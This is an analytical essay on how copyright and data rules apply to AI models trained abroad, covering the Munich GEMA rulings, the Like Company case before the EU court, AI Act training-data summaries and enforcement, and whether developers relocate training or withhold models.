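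This is fairly convincing about the six songs, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a famous tune by chance. The procedure is easier to criticise. The judges compared the notes themselves and refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches. An expert might have checked how often the model produced a recognisable melody for songs that were not in its training data.

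Models are more likely to memorize text that appears often in their training data, which also limits how many people can use GEMA's argument. A hit song appears on the web thousands of times, while a little-known novel may appear once. The novelist in Munich could be certain that the developer used her books and still be unable to get a paragraph of them out of the model. Getty's argument, if it succeeds in London, would help her more, because it depends on what the developer copied during training and not on what the model memorized.

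### Downloaded copies under the Munich rulings

The defendants in both GEMA cases were developers offering their own services. Suno denied that its model was on servers in Germany, but too late for the court to consider the denial. The court therefore accepted that the model was there and could treat the memorised songs as copies made in Germany.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that downloads an open-weight model. If the weights contain a song, a German company that saves them to a disk in Munich copies the song in Germany, even if the developer is elsewhere. No court has yet applied the Munich rulings to a company that only downloaded a model. If one did, GEMA could bring claims against German users of a Chinese model without proving anything about its training in China.

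Okoń expects that treating memorisation as infringement would favour closed models over open ones. A plausible reason is that the developer of a closed model can filter out lyrics or move the model out of Germany, while the developer of an open model can do neither for copies that other people have downloaded. Okoń adds that this might discourage the development of AI infrastructure in Europe.

Moving the servers abroad may help a closed developer less in Germany than in Britain. The Munich judges held that Suno infringed copyright a second time by offering the public access to a model that had memorised the songs. They considered the infringement complete once access was possible, even if nobody retrieved a song. This reasoning doesn't obviously depend on where the servers are, so it could cover a model that runs abroad but has users in Germany. The finding of direct infringement would not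 cover a model that memorises nothing, or one that reproduces songs only when users deliberately steer it toward them.

### American training before a German court

The Munich court went further and ordered Suno to stop reproducing the six songs for training in the United States. Conventus Law calls this part of the ruling unprecedented.

German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. The German court already had jurisdiction over the infringement in Germany, so it took on the American claims as well. It then applied American copyright law to the training, because Rome II required it to use the law of the country for which GEMA sought protection.

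Suno argued that its training was fair use, a defence that American courts assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The German judges found that none of these factors favoured Suno. They distinguished two American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, because the training material in those cases did not reappear in the outputs. Suno had obtained the recordings by bypassing a technical barrier that YouTube uses to prevent downloads, which the court treated as bad faith.

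The ruling has limited use for other rightsholders. Only collecting societies can combine foreign claims in this way, and only if at least one infringement took place in Germany. The novelist would therefore need a collecting society to bring a similar claim for her. American courts may decline to enforce the ruling, and Suno can appeal.

Even a successful claim of this kind would not apply German law to training abroad, because the court judged American training by American law. A developer that trains where the law permits it would not be liable for that training under the same approach. The approach helps rightsholders whose works a developer copied in breach of the training country's law and who would find it difficult to sue there.

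### The EU court's first case on generative AI

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle some of these points for all member states. Its first case on generative AI began with Like Company, a Hungarian company that runs news websites. One of the sites reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Google's Gemini chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and criticism from the public, neither of which the article mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

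The publisher Like Company sued Google under the right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their articles. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers given by Google's chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the Court an opinion proposing how to resolve the case, but the judges are free to disagree with it.

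In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Advocate General Szpunar recommends that the Court decline to answer the two questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

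In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the Advocate General still gives his views on training, for completeness. He presents this part as help for the Court and warns that he will sometimes offer "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. He considers that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The headings indicate he accepts that training involves reproducing works, so developers need the exception. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a Google-funded study, argues instead that training is not, as such, reproduction.

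Szpunar's general rule is hard to reconcile with the Suno judgment. The Munich judges agreed that the exception applies to training in principle, but added that it does not apply at all if developers can't prevent memorisation. Large models commonly memorise some of their training data, so on a strict reading of that remark, the exception would cover little generative AI training.

If the Court adopts his general rule, training abroad will matter less for copyright than the dispute over territoriality suggests, because a developer in Paris could lawfully train on most of what it finds on the open web. A developer overseas would have an advantage mainly for works whose owners have opted out and for works that neither developer can lawfully access in Europe. If the novelist opted out, the developer in Paris would have to comply, but copyright alone would not extend her choice to training overseas.

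Szpunar also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU and whether the trained model is itself a reproduction, but he calls this part of the case hypothetical. If the judges follow his main recommendation, they will leave both questions undecided, and the disagreement between London and Munich will continue. A separate case about the mining exception, concerning the image dataset LAION, is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

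Before the opinion, a group of academics warned in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the problem of consent or fair payment for creators. Okoń is similarly concerned that stricter rules on the weights of open models may move users to foreign services while doing little for authors.

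Szpunar is more willing to find infringement in a chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat facts, but a chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or another effective barrier to retrieve an article, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that a user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if its business model inherently involves such use or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Rijo reports that Like Company's own example probably fails this test, since most of the dolphin summary was not in the article.

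None of these conditions depends on where the model was trained. A Hungarian company that connected a downloaded Chinese model to a news search would presumably face the same test as Google.

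## Can a country set conditions on how imported models were trained?

The European Union bans growth hormones for beef cattle and refuses imported beef from cattle that received them. A rancher in Texas can still use hormones, because the EU has no authority over him, but he can't sell that beef in Europe. A market-access condition for AI models works the same way. It doesn't control how models are trained abroad, but it restricts which models can be supplied in the country that sets it.

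Setting conditions on how a product was made is harder with weights than with beef, because a developer that gives its model away may not need European buyers, and downloads don't pass through a port. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the relevant part since August 2026.

### A copyright policy and a public summary

The Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, two duties concerning training data. Under Article 53(1)(c), providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. Under Article 53(1)(d), they must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

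The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of 10^23 operations of training compute for a model to count as general-purpose. The Commission justified that figure by estimating the compute used to train models with about one billion weights, so the smallest downloadable models can fall outside both duties. Norland's speech model, which fits on a laptop, might be one of them.

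The Act doesn't settle whether a provider must comply fully with its copyright policy duty, make reasonable efforts or merely have a formal policy. Quintais concludes that the wording implies at least some real compliance. The duty falls only on the provider of the model, so Common Crawl, which scrapes the web, and LAION, which compiles image datasets, have no duties under Article 53. Quintais finds it hard to see how a developer could ensure respect for opt-outs on pages that somebody else collected.

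Opting out is not simple either. A rightsholder can attach the opt-out to the place where a work appears, for example through instructions to crawlers in a website file, or to the work itself, for example in its metadata. Quintais cites a study by the EU's intellectual property office that found no single method had become standard. The choice matters because an instruction on a novelist's own website doesn't cover a chapter reprinted on a magazine's site.

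Providers write the summary using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, they must list their main datasets and describe the data they scraped, including which crawlers they used, when the crawlers ran, and the top 10 percent of scraped web domains. Under the text of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 107*, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that providers can protect trade secrets.

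The European Commission intends the summary to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to its *General FAQ*, but it gives them little more than a starting point. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the office won't check for individual works or decide copyright disputes. Copyright holders still have to prove in court that a developer used their work. A novelist in Munich might learn that a developer scraped a particular book-sharing site, but not whether her novel was among the books it took.

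If the developer trained in the United States, German copyright law doesn't apply to the training, but a summary published for the EU might help her bring a claim in an American court. The Law Society of Ireland warns that providers' disclosures in Europe may create legal exposure for them elsewhere.

### Why open-weight developers keep both duties

The AI Act exempts open-source models from several other duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, their developers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the models, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

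To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, charge nothing for access, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

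The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone. The Commission reasons that an open release reveals little about the model's training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

It is a little odd that a small foreign developer with a qualifying open model must publish a summary and keep a copyright policy but does not need a representative in Europe whom the AI Office can contact.

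### When does a downloadable model reach the EU market?

A provider "places" a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository for direct download. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. A Chinese company that posts weights on Hugging Face has therefore supplied them in the EU, even if it has no European customers.

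In the EU, then, posting one file for the whole world can count as supply in each country, a point that Norland's hypothetical ban left open. There is still some room to argue over whether a hobbyist or a university group is engaged in "commercial activity", and the Commission says that such questions need case-by-case assessment.

The guidelines also cover cases in which the model arrives through another company or changes on the way.

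| What happens | Who is the provider of the model | Training data the policy and summary must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A developer anywhere uploads weights for download in the EU | The developer | The developer's |
| A developer supplies a model outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a system sold in the EU | The developer | The developer's |
| A customer does this although the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU | The customer | Presumably the developer's |
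| A company modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute | The company, for the modified model | Only the data used in the modification |
| A company modifies a model using less compute than that | The original developer | The original developer's |

A developer that clearly excludes the EU can avoid the duties, but a European firm that uses the model anyway takes them on. The firm would presumably have to summarise training data that it has never seen and nobody has documented, and the developer would have no reason to help. A cautious legal department would probably tell the firm to choose another model. The rule also stops a developer from escaping the Act by selling through a middleman abroad, unless the developer gives up the European market altogether.

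Few companies will modify a model enough to reach the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. For a model of fixed size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so a company in Munich would become the provider only if it trained the model on more than five trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens of customer correspondence would use a five-thousandth of that amount. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

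If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 10^23 operations. If the developer actually used 5 × 10^24 but didn't disclose it, the Munich company's threshold is 50 times lower than it would otherwise be. Companies that build on foreign open weights are the most likely to be in this position, though even the lower threshold is far above the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning.

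Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain the model or make it unlearn anything if that is impossible, or if retrieving information about its training would be disproportionately difficult, but they must say so and explain why. Because people keep building on models for years after release, much of what Europeans download today falls under these looser rules.

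### Must a model trained in Japan respect European opt-outs?

Recital 106 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, covers foreign training. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider supplying the EU market should comply with the copyright policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

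Legal scholars disagree about how much this achieves. Quintais borrows an example from the German law professor Alexander Peukert, in which a company trains a model entirely in Japan, where copyright law is more permissive, ignores a European rightsholder's opt-out from text and data mining, and then offers the model in the EU.

On the narrow reading, which Quintais defends, the company respected every copyright rule that applied to it by following Japanese law. Recitals are not binding, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create rights or duties. The binding provision, Article 53(1)(c), requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't govern copying in Japan. Quintais thinks it would be odd to fine the company for failing to comply with a rule that didn't apply to it. Meta and Google funded the project behind his 2025 policy brief, but he had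 already made the same argument in a blog post on the first draft of the EU's code of practice.

Supporters of a broad reading start from Article 2(1)(a), a binding provision that applies the AI Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Giuseppe Abbamonte concludes that the copyright policy is a condition of market entry, like a product safety standard. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further, arguing that EU copyright directives take direct effect against private companies outside the EU. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can apply to the copying itself, because copying is essential to making a model that Europeans will use. Quintais replies that both copyright law and the Act treat training a model and supplying it as separate acts.

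Peukert calls these approaches minimalist and maximalist and offers a compromise in which the duty applies if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. In his blog post, Quintais thought ordinary territoriality already led to this result, but by 2025 he doubted it would work. Many websites keep copies on servers around the world to speed up access, so a crawler in California that visits a Munich newspaper may receive the page from a machine in Virginia. The Court of Justice has also held, in *Wintersteiger*, that a server's location can't determine where the event behind a legal claim took place if that location is uncertain.

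Quintais seems right that recital 106 does not turn lawful Japanese training into copyright infringement. His argument is weaker on the policy duty. A policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" could mean obeying whichever EU rules apply to the provider, or it could mean meeting the standard those rules set even where they don't apply. Courts can't use a recital to create a duty, but they do use recitals to choose between possible meanings of an article. The first reading would give recital 106 almost no effect, since the recital is about foreign training. No court has settled the point, and the Court of Justice may avoid it in *Like Company*, where the Advocate General treated training outside the EU as hypothetical.

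The dispute affects what the AI Office can punish. On the broad reading, it could fine the company in the example for ignoring European opt-outs in Japan. On the narrow reading, it could fine the company only for lacking a policy that covers the rules that apply to it, such as those on scraping inside the EU. The public summary requirement is less controversial. Recital 106 concerns only the policy, and Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary of the training content without mentioning where the training took place.

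The Act gives rightsholders no compensation on either reading of the policy duty. Quintais notes that breaching the Act is not in itself copyright infringement, and that individuals can complain to the AI Office but cannot sue under the Act.

### The code of practice as a way around the dispute

Providers can also accept the wider duty voluntarily. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets providers demonstrate compliance by keeping a set of promises. Quintais read the first draft, from November 2024, as "voluntary extraterritoriality," because signatories would supply the EU only with models that had complied with its copyright law throughout their development. They would also check whether outside dataset suppliers had respected opt-outs. He considered this more promising than the recital because nobody can object when a company chooses to waive a territorial limit.

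The third draft was vaguer. According to Quintais, it no longer mentioned recital 106, and its promises about web crawling could cover crawling anywhere or only crawling within the reach of EU law.

The Commission rewards companies that sign the code. It concentrates on whether they follow it, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way and may face more requests for information. The benefits of signing matter most to companies that expect to deal with the Commission regularly, and much less to a laboratory that posts weights and has no business in Europe.

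The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so it made no promises on copyright. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models in the EU without meaningful summaries, although the code they had signed committed them to publishing summaries.

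### Which developers have published summaries?

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press in March 2026, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary that followed the template. Hugging Face and Swiss AI, much smaller developers that release their models openly, had done so. The template is therefore not too burdensome for a small team, at least one that already documents its data.

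The approach of enforcement made a clear difference. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had been grading the summaries using a method published as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reported 39 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. It estimated that about 20 models lacked one, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline.

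AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although it also listed Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies releasing models. AIAL may have missed some summaries, because it found several of the others only after a long search. OpenAI's, for instance, was on a general help page. But if the count is roughly right, Alibaba, the developer of the most-downloaded open models, has not met the EU's basic disclosure requirement for its new models.

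Many of the summaries that do exist contain little that a rightsholder could use. AIAL graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. Most providers say they used Common Crawl but don't give the version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domains. Mistral, the main European developer of open weights, published separate summaries for related models, which AIAL found helpful. But it did not name its crawlers, so a website owner can't tell which ones to block.

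A provider with a poor grade from AIAL may still have complied with the law, because the researchers wrote their own criteria from the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, and the AI Office may be satisfied with less. The missing domain lists are harder to excuse, because the template explicitly calls for them.

### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the Office now expects providers to have finished their documents, appointed a representative where they need one, and either signed the code or complied in another way.

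Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the recipients had either not published the training summary or not answered informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, adds that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. At least one Chinese developer probably received a letter, since many summaries from China were missing.

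If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. The Commission can also test a model itself, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can demand access to the model to do so, including to source code. On the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office presents fines and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as powers for when talks are not enough.

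The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15 percent of its annual turnover.

The Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office, customers or bank account in Europe. Courts generally don't enforce another government's penalties, so it could hardly count on a court in Beijing to help. It has far more influence over Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, than over a laboratory that only posts weights. The Commission's power to order a recall is its least useful one for open weights, because the developer can't retrieve copies that other people hold.

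An order to withdraw a model could still stop the developer from offering new versions to Europeans, as downloads or as a hosted service. But Article 53 imposes duties only on providers, so a company in Munich that already uses the model faces no penalty under it. The company can keep running the model even if the developer has published no summary of its training data and answered no letters. This is probably the biggest gap in the EU's design for a government that wants people at home to use only models with lawfully obtained training data.

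The AI Office has also had little time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement was already prominent by October 2026. No fine under Article 53 had made the news by early December.

### Disclosure in California, royalties in India

California requires less than the EU. Its law AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training datasets, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes. Since January 2026, the law has applied to systems available to Californians, whether free or paid, wherever the developer trained them. Developers must say, among other things, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

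AB 2013 doesn't require developers to have a copyright policy or respect opt-outs. A developer that trained on pirated novels abroad can comply by describing its datasets honestly. The law avoids the dispute over territoriality because it regulates only what a company tells Californians about a product it offers them. But it changes how developers train only if disclosure embarrasses them or gives somebody grounds to sue.

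In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and authors could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties to a central body once they commercialised their systems, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. The royalties would depend on revenue, which is much easier to observe than the contents of a training dataset.

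Open weights complicate this plan because the company that trains a model and the company that earns money from it are often different. Suppose the royalty were 1 percent, and an Indian firm earned 500 million rupees from a chatbot built on free Chinese weights. The Chinese developer would owe nothing because it earned nothing in India. If India charged the Indian firm instead, the firm would owe 5 million rupees for training that it didn't do. A foreign developer that does sell in India could object that it needs no Indian licence because it copied nothing there. India could respond by making payment a condition of sale, as the EU does with its summary, but then it would need a way to deal with developers who refuse.

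The European Parliament prefers stricter conditions on market access. In a resolution of March 2026, it called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model available in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and for developers to list the protected works they had used. It also rejected letting developers train on everything in exchange for a flat fee, an arrangement close to the one the Indian committee proposed.

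The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation. It still bears on the argument over recital 106, because the Parliament would have had less reason to ask for legislation if the Act already clearly required foreign developers to follow EU copyright standards. An itemised list would help the novelist in Munich far more than the present summary, since she could look up her own books. But developers would probably resist it more strongly, and those who already ignore the summary are unlikely to produce the list.

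### Personal data and the company that uses the model

European privacy law goes further than the AI Act in that it can place a duty on the company that uses a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in a December 2024 opinion. The Irish regulator had asked what happens when somebody deploys a model that its developer trained unlawfully on personal data.

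The answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If the model is anonymous and its use involves no personal data, EU privacy law doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer broke that law in training it. Similarly, in the Munich court's song lyrics case, liability for the weights depended on what the model had memorised.

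If the model contains personal data, a company that deploys somebody else's model should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The Board suggests considering where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the company deploying the model also developed it unlawfully, whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too depends on the case.

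Under the Board's approach, a hospital in Lyon that downloads a Chinese open-weight model to summarise patient letters can't simply say that the training happened elsewhere. But if the developer has published no training summary and no regulator has investigated it, the hospital has little to assess and may conclude in good faith that it found no evidence of a breach. The missing summaries therefore weaken the privacy rule as well as the copyright one.

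The Board's opinion guides national regulators but doesn't bind courts, and regulators would need time to examine even a few popular models. National regulators do have a practical advantage over the AI Office, because the hospital is in Lyon and has a copy of the model on its own servers. If a French regulator decides that the hospital's use is unlawful, it can order the hospital to stop.

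## Do developers comply, train elsewhere or withhold their models?

A developer facing strict national rules on training data can comply, train its models in another country, or withhold them from the country that made the rules. Governments considering such rules mostly worry about losing developers and models. Each of the three responses has been documented, but much of the debate rests on predictions, some from studies that AI companies paid for.

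### Where training happens and why

Britain is a good place to look for developers moving their training abroad because its copyright law is strict. A company that trains there on copyrighted works usually needs a licence, since the British exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment of four options for reform, reports no known training of the most capable "frontier" models in British data centres.

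Developers can train models abroad without moving their researchers. Google DeepMind is based in London and has produced frontier models, but it trained them in other countries. Work on frontier models contributed about £2 billion to the British economy in 2024. Britain has kept many of the researchers, but it has lost, or never had, the stage of the work in which developers copy the data.

British companies' share of notable AI models has still fallen, from about 11 percent between 2010 and 2014 to 3 percent between 2020 and 2024 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier, but that the supply of computing power and the cost of energy may also explain the decline. Copyright is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because British copyright law changed little over those years, though the law may have mattered more as developers began to need far more text.

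Japan and Singapore are a better test, because both have copyright exceptions that cover commercial training. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Japan lets developers use works without permission if they don't intend anyone to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express. Singapore goes further by letting developers use even pirated copies if they didn't know the copies were pirated, though it does require lawful access to the works.

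The government gives no example of a developer that moved its training to Japan or Singapore, though Singapore would be one of the most attractive places in the world if copyright decided where companies train. It expects permissive law to be only one factor among several. Chinese, American and European developers account for nearly all the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, which leaves very little for developers based in Japan or Singapore. This is only indirect evidence that copyright doesn't decide where companies train, because an American company could train in Singapore without moving its headquarters.

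Large AI firms told the government that they usually train in the United States, but the law is uncertain there too. Developers there rely on fair use, and rightsholders have reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases against them. Developers seem willing to accept that risk to train where the chips, investors and skilled staff are.

Copyright law could still act as a minimum requirement. A developer might rule out countries where training is clearly unlawful, then choose among the rest by the price of chips and electricity. In that case, Britain would gain little from copying Singapore's exception unless it also had cheaper energy, and cheaper energy alone wouldn't attract frontier training. The government similarly expects a broad exception to remove one major obstacle but leave others in place.

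It reports that companies spent about £2.2 billion on training datasets, roughly 1 percent of global investment in AI in 2024. The main costs of training are staff, hardware and energy. Data's share is low partly because developers take so much of it from the web for free, so the figure doesn't show what they would pay if they needed a licence for all of it.

### Who pays for the relocation studies?

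Most of the evidence that strict copyright law drives companies away comes from surveys and economic projections. According to a survey that the UK government cites, about one in three British AI start-ups are considering relocating, though many may never move. More than a quarter gave better funding and a larger market as reasons, and just over a tenth mentioned regulation.

The government is fairly open about who paid for the other studies it uses. Microsoft commissioned a survey in which 39 percent of British firms that already mine data called legal risk a barrier to using more AI. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members mostly want a data mining exception, commissioned research suggesting that current copyright law would limit future investment. It also found that countries with flexible copyright rules attract more AI investment relative to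 their size, but the government notes that this doesn't show the rules caused the investment. The United States presumably accounts for much of the pattern, and it differs from other countries in many ways besides fair use.

Meta paid for the most dramatic estimate. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, projects that an unrestricted mining exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. The projected gain under the EU's present opt-out system is €942 billion, which is €258 billion less because rightsholders can refuse.

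Those figures are consistent only if requiring permission for every work would eliminate the entire €1.2 trillion. That is a very strong assumption when weights are open, because European companies could still use models trained abroad without permission. If most of the economic gain comes from using AI, a ban on unlicensed training in Europe would threaten much less of it than a ban on using the resulting models. Biga also warns that strict rules could push companies into more permissive countries, but presents this as a risk for legislators to consider.

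Meta's funding doesn't make the projection wrong, and its critics have interests too. In a survey by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99 percent of creators said that AI developers had scraped their work without consent, though few could know this for certain. In another survey by an organisation that manages artists' rights, only 22 percent had identified a use of their work and 63 percent were unsure.

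### Who can't train abroad?

Relocation is easiest for companies that train general models on public web pages, since they can rent servers almost anywhere. It is harder for a small firm that adapts an existing model, which may not be able to afford advice on another country's law and may find it difficult to take the specialist data it needs abroad. The UK government says that fine-tuning for a particular task often takes place in Britain.

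A start-up in Leeds that wants to fine-tune a Chinese model on legal textbooks therefore usually needs the publishers' permission. It can pay for a licence or use only its own documents. Many firms presumably do one or the other already. British law doesn't seem to be a problem for most companies that only use AI. In an official survey, about 1 percent of all businesses said copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI.

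Because developers can train abroad, British law gives authors little bargaining power over works that anyone can read online. Authors have more when they can control access. The UK government counts about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 between four American AI companies and content owners with British parent companies. Most of the deals seem to cover private or restricted material. A newspaper with a good paywall can therefore sell its archive to a developer in California, whatever British law allows, but an illustrator who posts her work on social media cannot withhold it from developers.

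### Licences that exclude Europe

Companies have also kept models away from particular countries, although the evidence comes from a few cases. In 2024, Meta cancelled the EU release of a frontier model in its Llama family and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, according to the UK government. The terms for Meta's multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, deny rights to users based in the EU. The government's account doesn't link Meta's decision to copyright, so the case is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a copyright rule.

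The Chinese company Tencent excluded more countries in its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image model it released in September 2025. The licence's opening lines, as recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB, an online collection of software licences, exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea and give no reason. The EU's AI Act can't be the full explanation, because the United Kingdom has no equivalent law.

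Tencent excluded these places only in the terms of its licence, which points to copies of the model on Hugging Face and ModelScope. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page links to an earlier Tencent language model, from July 2025, that is also on Hugging Face. Europeans can therefore find that model through a European website, although its licence does not allow them to use the files.

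The licence still had some effect. A bank's lawyers would probably refuse a model that comes with no rights in their country, even if nobody expects Tencent to sue. The exclusion may also have given Tencent some protection from the AI Act, since a developer that clearly excludes the EU passes its duties to any European company that uses the model anyway. It mattered to at least one individual too. When Tencent removed it from a later model, Hy3, the Hugging Face user ilintar posted *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, thanking the company as "a person in the EU" for listening to feedback.

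Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in April 2026 with geographic restrictions, then dropped them in the full release, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. The full release uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use anywhere, and Tencent says developers worldwide may download the model. Tencent is also offering Hy3 to businesses through a South Korean partner, so it has returned to at least one of the other countries it had excluded. The announcements concern only Hy3, and the older models presumably keep their old terms.

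Tencent probably dropped the exclusion to gain more users, as VentureBeat reports that the restrictions had held back adoption. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found no training summary from Tencent in August 2026, so there is little sign that the company had decided to meet Europe's disclosure rules.

### If Britain applied its copyright law to imported models

A country could try to stop developers gaining from training abroad by requiring imported models to meet its own copyright law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*, the most popular option in the UK government's consultation would have required licences for all AI development, including models trained elsewhere. The government expects that developers who refused to pay would delay releasing their models in Britain or withdraw them.

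The decision would depend on whether British sales covered the cost of the licences. The government has too little data to estimate either figure, but Microsoft's deal with the publisher HarperCollins reportedly pays authors $2,500 for each book used in training. At that rate, a developer would pay authors $250 million for 100,000 books, and publishers would want a share on top. A company with billions in British sales might accept this. A developer that gives its weights away earns almost nothing from British downloads, so it would have no commercial reason to pay.

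If developers withheld their leading models from Britain, the government expects that British companies would rely on less capable ones. Start-ups that build on foreign models would suffer most, because few of them can train a replacement. Authors would gain less than they hoped, because a developer that leaves Britain pays for no licences and can keep training on their books abroad. The government puts the potential gain from adopting AI at £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, so even a modest delay in adoption could be expensive.

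Think tanks disagree about how likely this is. The Centre for British Progress predicts that a full licensing requirement would greatly reduce the use of AI in Britain, while the Social Market Foundation expects adoption to continue at pace whatever Britain decides. A survey by ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, found that nearly 60 percent of EU and British developers had experienced launch delays, but the government can't tell how many of the delays were related to copyright.

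The EU is the closest real example, and the government acknowledges that developers have not withdrawn leading models there in response to its transparency rules. That is some reassurance, but the policy on opt-outs and summary of the data that the EU requires cost far less than a licence for every work.

The forecast also fits hosted models better than open weights. OpenAI can stop serving British customers, who would then have to find another model. If Alibaba stopped offering Qwen in Britain, only companies that care about the law would stop using their copies. This is hypothetical for now, because the government has said that it won't reform copyright until it is confident the changes will work. The current law therefore stays in place, as the law firm Wiggin also concludes.

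### What does a model lose without opted-out pages?

Some developers have trained models only on data whose owners haven't objected. Their results show roughly how much performance a model loses through compliance. If the loss is small, developers have less reason to train elsewhere or withhold their models.
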